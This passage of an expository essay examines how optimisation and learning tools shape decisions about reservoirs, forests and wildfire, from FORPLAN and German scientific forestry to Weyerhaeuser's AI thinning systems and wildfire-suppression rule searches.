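None of the learning algorithms beat the engineers' method on this measure. Part of the gap in 2025 probably came from differences in the amount of training. Each learning algorithm had 200,000 simulated months, while EMODPS had 20,000 evaluations, or 4.8 million months if each evaluation covered the full 20 years.

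Hypervolume also exaggerates differences, because it multiplies the objectives together. A single rule that scores 9 percent lower than another on each of four objectives has about 69 percent of the other's hypervolume, and one that scores 25 percent lower on each of six has about 18 percent. GPI-LS was therefore not as far behind on the Susquehanna as its hypervolume suggests, though it was still clearly worse.

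EMODPS returned an average of 845 rules for the Nile, and GPI-LS returned 28. Osika and colleagues suggest that a shorter list may help decision-makers, and it surely would, because ministers will not compare 845 release rules. But whoever shortens the list decides which compromises the ministers see. The list may also omit compromises because the search program failed to find them. In a study of farm water, *A Multiobjective Water Allocation Model for Economic Efficiency and Environmental Sustainability* (2026), one off-the-shelf program largely failed to produce a representative set of trade-offs, and another found only part of the set.

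### Uses that nobody scored

A Pareto set contains trade-offs only among the objectives someone included. Suppose fish live in the river below the invented reservoir, and canals carry the town's and farms' water straight from the dam. One rule gives the town 25, the farms 65 and the river nothing. Another gives them 24, 64 and 2. If nobody scores the river, the first rule dominates the second, and the program discards the second. A single weighted reward would also have left the river dry, but a Pareto set can give people the false impression that they have seen every reasonable option.

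The Nile study has no objective for river ecology, fishing or customary uses, such as planting on the banks as the annual flood recedes. Osika and colleagues write that Sudan has come to see the Ethiopian dam as a possible protection against floods. But the study's only objective for Sudan is irrigation, so protecting Sudanese towns from flooding would not improve a rule's score.

Designers often protect the environment with a minimum flow instead. In the invented example, a minimum of 5 would guarantee the river 5, but the program would not be rewarded for releasing more, even if a little more would do a lot of good. Many fish also need a seasonal flood to spawn, and a dam can meet a minimum flow every day without providing one. On the Susquehanna, the environmental objective measures shortfalls against the federal regulator's minimum flow. A separate recreation objective counts the peak-season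 weekend days when the lake is high enough.

The obvious remedy is to add objectives, and some studies do. *Fill-and-Spill* (2024), which trained RL rules for Folsom Reservoir in California, lists environmental flows among the demands, along with farms, cities and hydropower. But adding objectives makes the search harder. GPI-LS nearly matched EMODPS with four objectives and fell far behind with six, although the two tests also used different rivers. Developers therefore have a technical reason to leave out uses that are hard to measure.

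If a community's customary right to water is one score among several, the Pareto set will include rules that sacrifice it for more electricity. But a right usually means that others may not make that trade without the community's consent. It is therefore better to treat the right as a fixed requirement that every rule must meet, provided the community helps to set that requirement.

### Whether visible trade-offs settle the dispute

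Every rule in the Nile set assumes that one program operates all four dams. But Ethiopia controls its own dam, and the countries would have to agree to coordinate before they could use any of the rules. The set could still help them by showing, for example, that a small loss of hydropower would prevent a large irrigation shortage, but it doesn't give Ethiopia a reason to accept that loss.

The Colorado River is a real test of how much such information achieves. Seven American states share the river, and the rules for its two largest reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead, expire after 2026. From December 2023 to March 2026, the federal government ran a public website where anyone could design a way of operating the reservoirs and simulate the results. The Bureau of Reclamation's environmental impact statement, *Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations Final EIS* (2026), reports that people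 entered more than 500 strategies, which helped to shape the options the government studied. From its own modelling, the government also concluded that early proposals from both groups of states were unsuitable as a basis for running the two reservoirs together, which gave it grounds to reject them.

The states still reached no long-term agreement. All seven were considering one option in 2025, but the talks later moved away from it. The federal government then chose a ten-year framework that sets limits and procedures, with detailed operating rules to be issued about every two years. The Interior Department (2026) issued the first set of rules in August, for 2027 and 2028.

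Nevada sued the Interior Department within days over cuts to its Colorado River allocation. The decision could reduce the state's 300,000 acre-feet a year by up to 213,556, or 71 percent (Heath, 2026, *Nevada sues Interior over cuts to 'already meager' Colorado River water allocation*). Arizona joined a lawsuit against the plan in October, alleging that the cuts would devastate its economy (Myskow, 2026, *Arizona Joins Lawsuit Challenging the Federal Government's Plan for the Colorado River*).

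The simulations may well have improved the options, and nobody can know how the talks would have gone without them. But the states were arguing over who should take the cuts, and understanding the trade-offs better also lets each state see what it stands to lose. A learned Pareto set would have given them more options to compare, but no reason to accept less water, and it would not have changed who had the authority to decide when they could not agree.

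## German scientific forestry and FORPLAN: forests planned by calculation

From the late eighteenth century, foresters in the German states measured forests as stores of timber, calculated how much to cut each year, and replanted with trees that made the calculation easier. Around 1980, the US Forest Service began using a computer model called FORPLAN to plan its forests. Neither method involved machine learning, but both concentrated on calculating timber, and enough time has passed to see how the forests and the plans turned out.

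### Counting trees in the German states

German rulers earned money from their forests and worried about running out of wood. By 1713 silver mining had cleared almost all the trees around Freiberg in Saxony, according to the Goethe-Institut's *The History of the German Forest*. That year Hans Carl von Carlowitz, a mining official, called for the "continuous, constant and sustainable use" of forests.

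Later foresters turned this into a cutting plan by dividing a forest into as many equal plots as the trees took years to mature. Suppose a forest covers 1,000 hectares and its trees need 100 years to mature. A crew cuts and replants 10 hectares a year and returns to the first plot a century later. If a mature hectare holds 500 cubic metres of wood, the owner gets 5,000 cubic metres every year. The plan assumed that the trees on a plot were all the same age and grew at a known rate, which was not true of natural mixed forests.

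The political scientist James Scott describes in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) how German foresters estimated the timber in a forest. Crews hammered a coloured nail into every trunk, using a different colour for each of five tree sizes. The nails missing from their boxes showed how many trees of each size there were, and the foresters used tables to convert those counts into volume. They then changed the forest to suit the tables, clearing mixed stands and planting blocks of spruce or pine, which grew fast, sold well and were easy to measure.

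Villagers also used the forest for grazing, firewood, medicines and animal bedding. None of these uses appeared in the volume tables, just as maximum sustainable yield (MSY) leaves out everything about a fishery except the catch.

### Scott's account of the losses

According to Scott, the first generation of planted conifers grew very well because it drew on soil that the old mixed forest had built up, but the second often grew poorly. He quotes the German forester Richard Plochmann, who in 1968 put the loss at 20 to 30 percent of production after two or three generations of pure spruce. Scott adds that uniform stands were more vulnerable to storms and insects.

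In the 1,000-hectare forest, a 25 percent loss would reduce the yearly harvest to 3,750 cubic metres, but not until the second generation matured, 200 years after planting began. Foresters could measure young trees sooner, but by the time the oldest second-generation trees were 30, the second generation would cover 300 hectares and first-generation spruce would already cover the other 700.

Historians have complicated this account. Richard Hölzl has shown that German foresters were warning about disease and poorer soil under planted monocultures by the 1880s, and in 1886 Karl Gayer, a forestry professor in Munich, published a book advocating mixed forests. These warnings support Scott's view of the risks but not his picture of a profession that failed to notice them. Some of the soil was already poor before the conifers were planted, because villagers had removed nutrients by raking up leaf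 litter for bedding. Scott links the losses to the word *Waldsterben*, or forest death, but Germans began using it widely only in the early 1980s, for damage that scientists blamed on air pollution.

Yield data do not show a general decline either. Foresters have measured experimental plots in central Europe since the 1870s. Hans Pretzsch and colleagues reported in 2014 that spruce and beech stands on these plots were adding volume 10 to 30 percent faster than in 1960. Longer growing seasons and nitrogen from polluted air may have hidden soil damage in some places. A better test would compare neighbouring first- and second-generation stands on the same soil in the same years. The losses Plochmann described were probably real on some sites, but they are weak evidence that planted spruce exhausts the soil everywhere.

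The evidence for Scott's point about vulnerability is stronger. Organikos' *The New Forestry In Germany* (2022) excerpts an article by the journalist Gabriel Popkin about Friederike and Jörg von Beyme, who bought a forest of nearly 500 hectares in eastern Germany in 2002, planning to sell its neatly arranged Norway spruce. One hillside went from green and shady to sun-blasted and covered in brambles within four years, part of a huge dieback that Popkin says climate change triggered. Ordinary yield tables describe stands that survive, so a forester could have predicted the growth of those trees correctly for decades and still lost the timber.

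### A national forest as a linear program

American forestry schools taught the European ideal of a forest with equal areas of trees of each age and a steady harvest. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Forest Service Planning* (1992), a study by a research agency of the US Congress, explains that this ideal was hard to apply to national forests that nobody had managed before, many of them full of old trees. The National Forest Management Act of 1976 required detailed plans and generally limited each forest's timber sales to an amount it could supply every year "in perpetuity". In December 1979 the Forest Service made FORPLAN its main tool for preparing the plans.

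FORPLAN grew out of earlier programs for scheduling timber harvests. It used linear programming, a mathematical method for finding the best combination of activities within fixed limits. The decision variables are the quantities planners can choose, such as the area of each kind of land to manage in each way. The program maximises an objective, which in FORPLAN was present net value, meaning the value of timber, recreation and other outputs minus costs, with later years discounted. The constraints are the limits, such as the area of land available.

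Suppose a forest has two stands of 100 hectares each. The old stand holds 400 cubic metres of timber per hectare and has stopped growing. The young stand holds 100 now and will hold 300 in the next decade. Timber earns $50 a cubic metre, which planners discount to $34 if they sell it a decade later. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the hectares of the old stand cut in the first and second decades, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the same for the young stand, the program maximises

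$$50\,(400a_1 + 100b_1) + 34\,(400a_2 + 300b_2)$$

subject to

$$a_1 + a_2 \le 100, \qquad b_1 + b_2 \le 100,$$

$$400a_2 + 300b_2 \;\ge\; 400a_1 + 100b_1.$$

No variable can be negative. The last constraint, which foresters call nondeclining even flow, prevents harvests from declining. The table gives the best plan under each set of assumptions, in cubic metres.

| Assumptions | Cut in first decade | Cut in second decade |
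|---|---|---|
| No rule against decline | 40,000 | 30,000 |
| Harvest may not decline | 35,000 | 35,000 |
| Harvest may not decline, and 20 hectares of the old stand must remain | 31,000 | 31,000 |
| Harvest may not decline, and the young stand will reach 400 cubic metres per hectare | 40,000 | 40,000 |

Without the rule, the best plan is to cut the whole old stand at once and let the young one grow. Under the rule, planners must save 12.5 hectares of old trees for the second decade. FORPLAN solved the same kind of problem for hundreds of thousands of possible combinations, in plans covering a century or more. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that forest planners probably needed FORPLAN or something like it to check whether a harvest met the legal limit.

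### Cutting more now because of expected growth

In the last row of the table, a forester expects thinning and fertiliser to raise the young stand's future volume from 300 to 400 cubic metres per hectare. This adds 10,000 cubic metres to the expected supply over the two decades. Because the program can spread the total evenly, the first decade's cut rises by 5,000 cubic metres, all of it from the old stand. Foresters call this the allowable cut effect. If the treatment fails, the second decade's harvest is 30,000 cubic metres instead of 40,000, and no old trees are left to make up the difference.

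Fight and Schweitzer (1974), in *Sensitivity of allowable cuts to intensive management*, tested how strong the effect was on two areas of federal forest. Current cuts depended heavily on assumptions about long-term growth, especially where the forest started with more timber. Extra future growth can raise today's harvest only if there are enough mature trees to cut in the meantime. The Cato Institute's *Wasting Our National Forests*, a free-market critique of the rule, points out that the growth today's limit relies on may be several hundred years away.

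The Forest Service estimated that more intensive management could raise the national forests' allowable cut from 12.9 billion board feet in 1970 to nearly 20 billion by 1978. (A board foot is a piece of wood one foot square and one inch thick.) Trees planted in 1970 would still have been saplings in 1978, so most of the increase would have had to come from trees already standing.

The reasoning is sound if the trees grow as expected, and it gives an agency a reason to invest in young trees. The 1976 Act allowed harvests to rise on this basis but required the Forest Service to lower them at the end of a planning period if it could not do the work or did not receive the money. But a plan could run for up to 15 years, and lowering the harvest then would not bring back old trees that loggers had already cut.

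Harvests could fall when planners reran a model, even if each plan met the rule. *The declining even flow effect and the process of national forest planning* (Pickens, Kent and Ashton, 1990) examined how this can happen in a series of plans that maximise wealth. Suppose a forest has 60,000 cubic metres of timber that earns $50 a cubic metre and 40,000 on steep slopes that loses $10. With the same discounting, the best two-decade plan cuts 50,000 cubic metres of the profitable timber now and schedules the other 10,000 and all the steep-slope timber for the next decade. Discounting makes the later loss look small, and scheduling a large later harvest allows a large one now.

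Ten years later, planners run the model on the remaining forest. The best plan is now to cut the last 10,000 cubic metres of good timber, then the same amount of timber on steep slopes the decade after. The earlier plan and the new one both satisfy the rule, but the harvest has dropped by 80 percent. The Office of Technology Assessment thought further restrictions could make the problem insignificant.

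The Clinton St. Quarterly (1984) reports that Randal O'Toole, a forester who worked for environmental groups, called FORPLAN "shortsighted" because it readily assigned poor land to timber to maximise present net value. That is why the plan in the example includes the steep slopes, although logging them loses money.

### Wildlife and water as constraints

FORPLAN's objective could include recreation and other uses that planners could price. It left out the value of protecting endangered species, watersheds and scenery for their own sake, so planners could protect them on those grounds only through constraints. In the two-stand example, planners can require at least 20 hectares of old trees to remain. As with a minimum flow below a dam, keeping more than the minimum adds nothing to the score, so the highest-scoring plan leaves exactly 20 hectares.

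One advantage of a constraint is that no rise in timber prices can override it, but it is hard to decide where to set it. Linear programming can at least show the cost of tightening it. In the example, protecting one more hectare would mean giving up about $16,800 in discounted timber revenue, and planners could have asked the public whether that was worthwhile. The Office of Technology Assessment found that planners had seldom calculated such costs.

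The method also assumes that effects are proportional to the area cut, with no threshold at which a stream silts up or a species disappears. A plan to cut 77.5 hectares may not specify which ones, yet one large clearing above a stream can do far more damage than many small ones elsewhere. Field staff then had to move or shrink the planned cuts to suit the ground, so the model tended to overestimate how much timber a forest could supply.

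FORPLAN also favoured even-aged forests, the kind German foresters had created. Planners had much better yield data for clearcutting, which removes a whole stand at once, than for cutting a few trees of different ages at a time. The 1976 Act allowed clearcutting only where it was the best method, but the gap in the data made a fair comparison difficult.

To measure wildlife, planners had to choose indicator species, whose numbers were supposed to show the condition of a wider habitat. In Wisconsin's Chequamegon National Forest, the only ecological indicator for warm-water habitats was the muskellunge, a game fish. The state released muskellunge into the lakes and streams, so a rising count could simply mean that it had released more of them.

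FORPLAN was only one cause of the emphasis on timber. The Forest Service gave a quarter of its receipts to the states for roads and schools in counties with national forests. Most of that money came from timber, so these counties had a reason to support logging. Most Forest Service employees also believed that the agency rewarded timber production above other uses. A better objective function would not have changed those incentives.

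### Yield tables that few people had checked

Researchers and Forest Service staff discussed FORPLAN at two symposia in 1986. The proceedings of one, held in Colorado that November, were published as *Forplan* (Dyer and Hoekstra, 1987). *Analytical Tools and Information* (Hoekstra, Alward and colleagues, 1990), the agency's review of its planning methods, drew on both symposia and on questionnaires to staff. Symposium participants had complained of inadequate data, too much emphasis on timber and difficulty representing uncertainty. Analysts reported in the review that the main problems remained, but they generally agreed that the agency should use FORPLAN to revise its plans.

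The review also shows that many of the numbers were based on little evidence. Staff on the forests surveyed reported on 347 outputs, such as timber, forage and water. They had analysed 143 of these in FORPLAN, 90 of them with yield tables that predicted how the output would respond to management. They had checked the tables against actual forest data for only 14 outputs. They had not analysed 62 of the 347 outputs at all, although staff on at least one forest had identified 13 of those as an issue.

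Maximising tends to produce optimistic plans even when the errors in an unchecked table are random. Suppose ten treatments would all yield 300 cubic metres per hectare and cost the same, but the estimates range from 270 to 330. The program picks the treatment estimated at 330, and the forest then produces about 9 percent less than planned. A program that maximises a score in an inaccurate simulator can produce overly optimistic plans for the same reason.

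Some national forests overestimated how much timber they could sell. High Country News' *You can't cut them all* reports that congressional investigators found exaggerated sale quantities in three of the Northwest's most productive forests. The Deschutes forest in Oregon proposed harvesting 97.8 million board feet in 1993, but only 2.7 million was available. Planners had relied partly on aerial photographs and unrepresentative sample plots. They had also failed to account for land set aside for sensitive species, so the gap does not measure miscounted trees alone.

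The head of the Forest Service ordered planners at Montana's Kootenai forest to amend their plan after an appeal. Environmentalists accused the planners of inventing trees. The Spokesman-Review quotes a planner who denied this but admitted, "We overestimated some saw-timber acres."

### Who could question the model

K. Norman Johnson, FORPLAN's principal author, became a critic of the model. The Office of Technology Assessment quotes him calling it "a formidable way for the national forests to insulate themselves from their critics". Anyone who disagreed with a plan had to find the relevant assumption among thousands of inputs, in a program that differed from forest to forest. The Forest Service had used FORPLAN since 1980 but had no final user's guide until May 1986.

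In Hoekstra and colleagues' survey of 47 analysts and planners, 31 reported problems with records and documentation. Some forests had lost computer files or kept such incomplete notes that a new analyst could not repeat the work. Yet 34 said the analysis had a moderate to strong influence on decisions, and one complaint was that "people took FORPLAN and its results as gospel". Planners also often worked in isolation at a forest's headquarters and largely ignored the district staff, who knew the land and would have to carry out the plan.

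Even so, 37 of the 47 wanted to keep using FORPLAN. Many thought no other system was as good for comparing alternatives or organising the work. Its defenders also said it made foresters, biologists and hydrologists put their concerns in a common form, and stopped foresters from imposing their own preferences. *National Forest Planning is Promoting US Forest Service Acceptance of Operations Research* reports that middle managers were coming to accept the models and analysts as valuable aids.

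Many of the people surveyed had built their jobs around FORPLAN, so their support is not surprising, but they also knew its faults better than most outsiders. Their strongest argument is for using FORPLAN to explore choices. A manager could learn much more by comparing the rows of the two-stand table than by receiving only the row with the highest value.

### Why FORPLAN lost its central role

By 1990 the planning process had a poor reputation. The Forest Service had meant to complete 123 plans by 1985, but only 91 were final by July 1989 (Teeguarden 1990, *National Forest Planning Under RPA/NFMA*). Many participants found the process too complex, technical and expensive. Another review published by the U.S. Forest Service recommended that most national forests use a substantially simpler version of FORPLAN.

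The larger change was in the Forest Service's goals. In the early 1990s, court rulings to protect the northern spotted owl sharply reduced logging in the Pacific Northwest, and the agency adopted "ecosystem management", which puts the health of the forest ahead of a steady supply of wood. Calculating the largest harvest that would never decline mattered less once other limits kept actual harvests well below that level.

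Sessions and Johnson (1996) argued in *Forest Planning on the National Forests Under Ecosystem Management* that ecosystem management needed different planning tools. Planners had to represent fires and floods, and to know where each stand lay in relation to streams and habitat. They recommended newer search methods that could handle maps and chance events, along with pictures of the future landscape that the public could understand. Sessions and Johnson had tried this approach in California's Sierra Nevada, ranking goals by priority instead of using a single dollar total. In some areas, limiting damage to watersheds came first, followed by rebuilding old forest and making fires less severe.

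*Decision Support Systems for Ecosystem Management* (Mowrer, 1997) evaluated FORPLAN's successor, SPECTRUM, alongside 23 other systems that could support decisions about forests.

In one later forest plan, the U.S. Forest Service used SPECTRUM to show that timber removals would not exceed growth over 50 years. Under one option, though, growth would fall by about 41 percent between the first and fifth decades, so the forest could pass this test while growing much less wood than before. The planners also had to examine the ages of the trees, since older stands grow more slowly and are more vulnerable to insects and decay.

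## AI in timber harvesting and wildfire decisions today

FORPLAN scheduled harvests by area and left field staff to choose the trees. Timber companies are now developing software that works tree by tree. Weyerhaeuser, the largest private landowner in the United States, is building a digital model of more than 10 million acres and plans to combine it with 125 years of growth records. It also wants to put screens in logging machines to show operators which trees to cut. The screens are meant to maximise financial returns "decades down the line", according to Dezember (2026) in *America's Largest Landowner Is Using AI to Digitize the Forest*.

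### What Weyerhaeuser uses and what it plans

Two trade-press accounts, Wood Central's *Weyerhaeuser Trains AI to Map Every Tree in its 10M-Acre Estate* (2026) and Lesprom's *Weyerhaeuser targets 1 billion profit gain with AI forestry tools*, let readers distinguish Weyerhaeuser's working AI systems from its plans.

| Use | Status in spring 2026 |
|---|---|
| Monitoring mills, planning production and routing trucks | In use |
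| Measuring seedling survival from drone footage | Model trained |
| Map of each tree's size, species and spacing | Under construction |
| Driverless skidder, a machine that drags felled trees | In testing |
| Screen showing which trees to cut in a thinning | In development |
| Machines that cut, stack and trim trees with little human help | Future aim |

The seedling model works at level 1 because it estimates how many young trees survived. Weyerhaeuser plants more than 100 million seedlings a year, and foresters used to count the survivors on sample plots. Weyerhaeuser's *A Seed of an Idea Transforms Critical Timberlands Data Collection* describes a phone app for that work, which foresters across the company's southern forests were using by autumn 2021. Mistakes are easy to catch because a forester can recount a few plots.

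An operator controlled the driverless skidder from 400 miles away, and Weyerhaeuser hopes that one person will eventually run several. *Timber giant doubles down on AI expansion plans to maximize profits* (2026), a post on a rural-journalism blog, quotes Dezember's prediction that one person on site, with remote help, could operate the whole logging process. That would leave fewer people in the forest to notice a damaged stream or a diseased stand.

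Press accounts have exaggerated how much money depends on Weyerhaeuser's use of AI. Weyerhaeuser (2025) told investors that it aimed to make an extra $1.5 billion a year by 2030, and attributed $500 million of that to better prices. It expected only $150 million of the remaining $1 billion to come from its timberlands, and the announcement did not mention AI. Wood Central, however, reports that the company is seeking the full $1.5 billion without any rise in lumber prices.

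### Choosing which trees to leave

In a thinning, a crew fells some of the trees in a growing stand to give the others more room. Weyerhaeuser is developing a screen-based system for thinning with a Swedish company, Nordic Forestry Automation. The system's algorithm is meant to leave the strongest trees, with enough space to grow into valuable products such as utility poles.

Even a purely financial choice depends on an assumption about the future. Suppose a tree is worth $20 today and will be worth $60 as a pole in 25 years. If the company discounts future income at 4 percent a year, the pole is worth about $22.50 now, so the operator should leave the tree. At 5 percent it is worth about $17.70, so the operator should cut it. A small change in a setting that the operator never sees could change the decision for many trees.

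The results of such choices take decades to appear, so trials have measured more immediate effects. *Analysing the human–machine–forest interaction in cut‑to‑length harvesters* (Pohjala, 2026) tested an aid from the Finnish manufacturer Ponsse that uses a laser scanner to help operators leave the right density of trees. The aid raised productivity by 1.0 to 1.2 percent. In a separate test, marking the trees beforehand raised it by 2.7 to 2.8 percent. Nearly all the plots met Finland's recommendations for sustainable thinning with or without the aid, so there was little room for improvement by that standard. Less experienced operators said the aid helped them, but they are also the least likely to notice when it is wrong.

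Pohjala concluded that the investment would need to bring benefits beyond productivity to be worthwhile. One such benefit could be the records these systems keep. Forest Machine Magazine's *Södra rolls outs AI system for operator support during harvesting* describes a plan by Södra, a Swedish forestry group, to install Nordic Forestry Automation's system from late 2025. The forest owner receives a report of every tree cut or left, with the position of each remaining tree to the nearest centimetre. Ten years later, the owner could measure those trees and compare their growth with the prediction. A fair test would also need similar stands where experienced operators had chosen which trees to cut without AI help. Södra owns shares in the developer, so its enthusiasm is weak evidence of the system's benefits.

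Daily Baltic's *Algorithm selects trees for removal in forest trial* (2026) describes a trial in which researchers at the Estonian University of Life Sciences recorded the species, diameter, position and condition of the trees on 36 plots in a 74-year-old, mostly birch forest. Their algorithm first applied ecological criteria, such as keeping large living and dead trees and a variety of species. It then picked trees to remove, starting with those of poor quality or shaded by others, and produced a table marking each tree to cut or keep.

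It continued until the stand was close to the legal minimum basal area, the combined cross-section of the trunks at chest height. The minimum was 11.5 square metres per hectare, or about 163 trees if each is 30 centimetres thick. The ecological criteria therefore influenced which trees remained, but the legal minimum largely determined how many. As with FORPLAN's constraints, a limit meant to prevent overcutting became the amount to leave. The researchers left some neighbouring sections alone and clear-cut others, so they will be able to compare what grows back.

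### A public forest's many duties

Weyerhaeuser's managers can aim for profit within the law and the forestry standards the company follows. The US Forest Service manages 193 million acres for outdoor recreation, grazing, timber, watersheds, and fish and wildlife, and the law ranks none of these above the others. *Forest Service* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, explains that the agency must seek the combination of uses that best serves the American people, which need not be the one with "the greatest dollar return".

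A screen designed for Weyerhaeuser would therefore be a poor guide in a national forest. An old hollow tree may be useless as lumber but valuable to owls. To account for both, a developer would have to decide how much lumber to give up for an owl's nest, much as someone designing the reward for an AI that operates a dam has to weigh a flooded street against a dry field.

The Forest Service has one simple numerical target, the amount of timber it sells each year. Timber counts towards the target when a buyer signs the contract, though the buyer may take several years to cut it. GAO recommended additional goals that measure how timber sales affect the agency's other duties. The agency agreed, but GAO still lists the recommendation as open. Until those goals exist, software that helps the agency meet its targets will be more likely to favour timber, because the current target measures timber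 sales.

### Fewer staff and more timber to sell

The Forest Service lost about 20 percent of its workforce between January and September 2025, after an executive order directed agencies to prepare for large staff cuts. Another order, in March 2025, called for more timber production. To sell as much timber as before, each remaining employee would have to handle 25 percent more on average. The agency had already missed its timber target every year from 2014 to 2024, by about 10 percent on average, and officials partly blamed a lack of staff. But it met the target in 2025.

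Staff shortages are a strong incentive to delegate to AI. At one forest that GAO visited, half the posts in part of the timber programme were vacant. "Strike teams", which travel between forests to help with timber sales, had lost so many people that many had stopped functioning by May 2025. Where staff have no time to do a survey themselves, a drone survey may be much better than none.

Officials and outside groups suggested several ways to save work, including drones, laser scanning and digital boundaries in place of paint and signs. Another suggestion was for Forest Service staff to stop marking each tree and instead describe in writing the result they want, leaving the buyer's crew to select trees to match.

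If the description requires 100 healthy pines per hectare, many different selections would satisfy it, and a buyer with a harvesting algorithm could look for the most profitable one. Weyerhaeuser gains by leaving strong trees to grow because it owns its land, but a buyer in a national forest owns only the logs it removes and would rather take those trees now. AI software that the Forest Service had neither adopted nor tested could then be selecting which public trees to fell. The agency could ask for a tree-by-tree record like Södra's and check a sample on the ground, but that also takes staff.

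Faster timber measurements would remove only part of the delay. Staff also have to survey for rare species and historic sites, and near some protected habitat these surveys must span two years. A drone can estimate tree height far more easily than it can establish that a rare animal is absent. If the timber figures arrive in a week and the wildlife survey takes two summers, managers with a sales target will be tempted to treat the survey as an obstacle. Courts catch only some mistakes, since opponents sue over about 4 percent of the agency's timber projects.

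### Whether past growth predicts future growth

The three wildfires that burned more than 176,000 acres of Oregon's Willamette National Forest in 2020 damaged timber the Forest Service had already sold. Officials had to change or cancel contracts and resurvey some areas. Oregon State University's *How AI and digital twin forests are transforming forest management* argues that taking inventories every several years is no longer enough because fire, pests and climate change are altering forests more quickly.

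More frequent mapping corrects the estimate of what is standing now, but does not by itself correct the forecast of how those trees will grow. Weyerhaeuser's 125 years of records are valuable because they cover whole generations of planted trees, but the older records describe growth in a cooler climate. Forecasts based on such records could underestimate or overestimate growth, as central Europe's faster-growing test plots and dying spruce forests showed.

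A small rise in yearly losses adds up over the life of a plantation. Suppose a plantation would yield 400 cubic metres per hectare after 30 years without losses, but fire or insects destroy 0.2 percent of it in an average year. About 94 percent survives to harvest, for an average yield of 377 cubic metres per hectare. If the annual loss rises to 1 percent, only 74 percent survives and the average yield falls to 296, a drop of more than a fifth that a company would miss if it looked only at growth rates.

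Weyerhaeuser could test its model by fitting it to records up to 2000 and comparing its predictions with what happened afterwards, including how many trees died. It could then test the model again every few years using new scans. Neither kind of test can show how the trees will respond to a climate that has not yet occurred on any plot. Planners need a model of the processes behind growth and fire to predict that response, and a plan that still works if the model is wrong.

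### Planning for a forest that may burn

*Integrating Wildfire Risk into Robust Forest Management Optimization* (Labarre, Loustau and colleagues, 2026) adds wildfire risk to forest management optimization for the Landes de Gascogne in south-western France, Europe's largest continuous plantation forest. Fires burned more than 60,000 hectares there in 2022. Most of the trees are pine, and Labarre and colleagues wanted to know whether planting more oak would help.

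The study simulated five ways of managing pine and seven ways of managing oak, under two climate scenarios and in three 30-year periods. Its model calculates daily growth from weather, soil and management, and how much dry fuel builds up. The fire simulations started one fire per period during a long spell of high fire danger. When tested against 40 past fires, the fire model reproduced the range of extreme spread but underestimated fires of moderate intensity.

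They then used robust optimisation, which looks for a plan that performs acceptably in every scenario instead of the one with the best average. If $x_i$ is the share of the forest under management method $i$, and $k_i$ is what that method provides in a given scenario, the plan's score is

$$Q = \frac{\sum_i x_i k_i - k_{\min}}{k_{\max} - k_{\min}}.$$

Here $k_{\min}$ and $k_{\max}$ are the results of the worst and best single methods in that scenario. A score of 0 matches the worst and 1 matches the best. The program chooses the shares that maximize the lowest score. This step uses linear programming, as FORPLAN did, and no machine learning.

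A made-up choice between pine and oak shows why this favours mixtures. The figures are cubic metres of timber per hectare each year.

| Plan | No fire | Fire |
|---|---|---|
| All pine | 10 | 2 |
| All oak | 5 | 4 |
| Half of each | 7.5 | 3 |

The mixed forest scores 0.5 in both columns, and any other split scores less in one of them. But if the chance of fire is 10 percent, pine averages 9.2 and the mixture only about 7, so protecting against the bad case reduces the expected timber by nearly a quarter. This simple version of the program would choose the same mixture however unlikely the fire was. Labarre and colleagues reduced that problem by scaling the damage according to the probability of a similar fire.

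The reported plans are for the site and period with the greatest fire risk, the drier site in the late twenty-first century under high emissions. A mixed plan could guarantee 60 percent of the range for timber and for the greenhouse gas balance, but only 20 percent for carbon storage. On average, pine lost about one cubic metre of timber per hectare a year to fire and oak lost almost none, but oak could lose more stored carbon. Planting oak to protect the timber supply therefore does not necessarily protect the stored carbon.

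The 20 percent is a share of the gap between the worst and best methods on the list, so it does not mean that 80 percent of the carbon would burn. If the worst method stored 300 tonnes per hectare and the best stored 400, a plan at 20 percent would store at least 320. The percentage also depends on which methods are on the list. If a very poor method that stores 200 tonnes were added, the same 320 tonnes would be 60 percent of the range, although the forest would be no safer. Buyers of forest carbon credits should therefore ask for the guaranteed tonnes as well as the percentage.

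The simulations also began with an even mix of tree ages, so they left out the years an owner would need to convert a pine forest to oak. Still, the results suggest that companies planning long-term returns from detailed maps may face a larger risk from having so much pine, even if a thinning algorithm chooses the best trees in each stand.

### Fight the fire or let it burn

When lightning starts a fire in a US national forest, managers may fight it or let it burn. *Fast Optimization of Wildfire Suppression Policies with SMAC* (McGregor, Houtman and colleagues, 2017) searches for rules for making that choice. It simulates 100 years of fires in part of Oregon's Deschutes National Forest, divided into about a million small squares.

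Each rule was a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about whether a storm would probably put the fire out within eight days, how much fuel had built up, how dry the fuel was, and whether the fire season was near its start or end. A search program adjusted 14 thresholds in these questions. One 100-year run could take seven hours, so the program mostly used a faster substitute that joined pieces of earlier runs.

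McGregor and colleagues scored the results on five things.

| Component | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Firefighting cost | Spending less on crews and equipment |
| Air quality | Fewer smoky days |
| Ecology | Vegetation closer to the official restoration target |
| Recreation | Open stands of old ponderosa pine, which hikers and campers prefer |
| Timber | More wood harvested |

When the program optimised for only one goal, such as reducing smoke or cost, the best rule tended to be either "suppress all" or "let all burn", because a single goal usually favours the same action at every fire. If putting out a fire always reduces smoke, whether by two days or twenty, and smoke is the only concern, crews should fight every fire regardless of fuel or weather. Leaving a fire alone is always cheaper that day, so if cost is the only concern, crews should let every fire burn.

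A second objective makes the size of each effect matter. Suppose a smoky day subtracts one point and clearing out brush adds ten. Crews should then let a fire burn if it would add fewer than ten smoky days and fight it otherwise, so the rule now requires a forecast of smoky days. In the study, a score representing home owners combined air quality with recreation, and the best rule for that score called for fighting about 80 percent of fires and letting the rest burn.

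None of the five components of that score counted homes destroyed or people killed, so a rule could score well even if a town burned. The score for timber companies combined harvests with firefighting costs, and its best rule let most fires burn because simulated harvests were often high after a fire. These high harvests might be a real effect of logging regulations or an artifact of the program that scheduled the harvests. A timber company would want to know which before supporting the rule.

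When McGregor and colleagues ran the best rules in the full simulator, all of them scored lower than the fast version had predicted. The search had favoured rules that benefited from the fast version's errors, much as FORPLAN favoured treatments with overestimated yields. Only the home owners' rule clearly beat the alternatives in about 50 full runs. The simulator drew its weather from past records, so it could not produce a fire season worse than any in them.

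### What suppressing every fire did

From 1935, the Forest Service followed something close to a "suppress all" policy, aiming to control every fire by 10 a.m. on the day after it was reported. It did not fully abandon that policy until the 1970s. The policy looked successful when measured by the number of small fires put out quickly.

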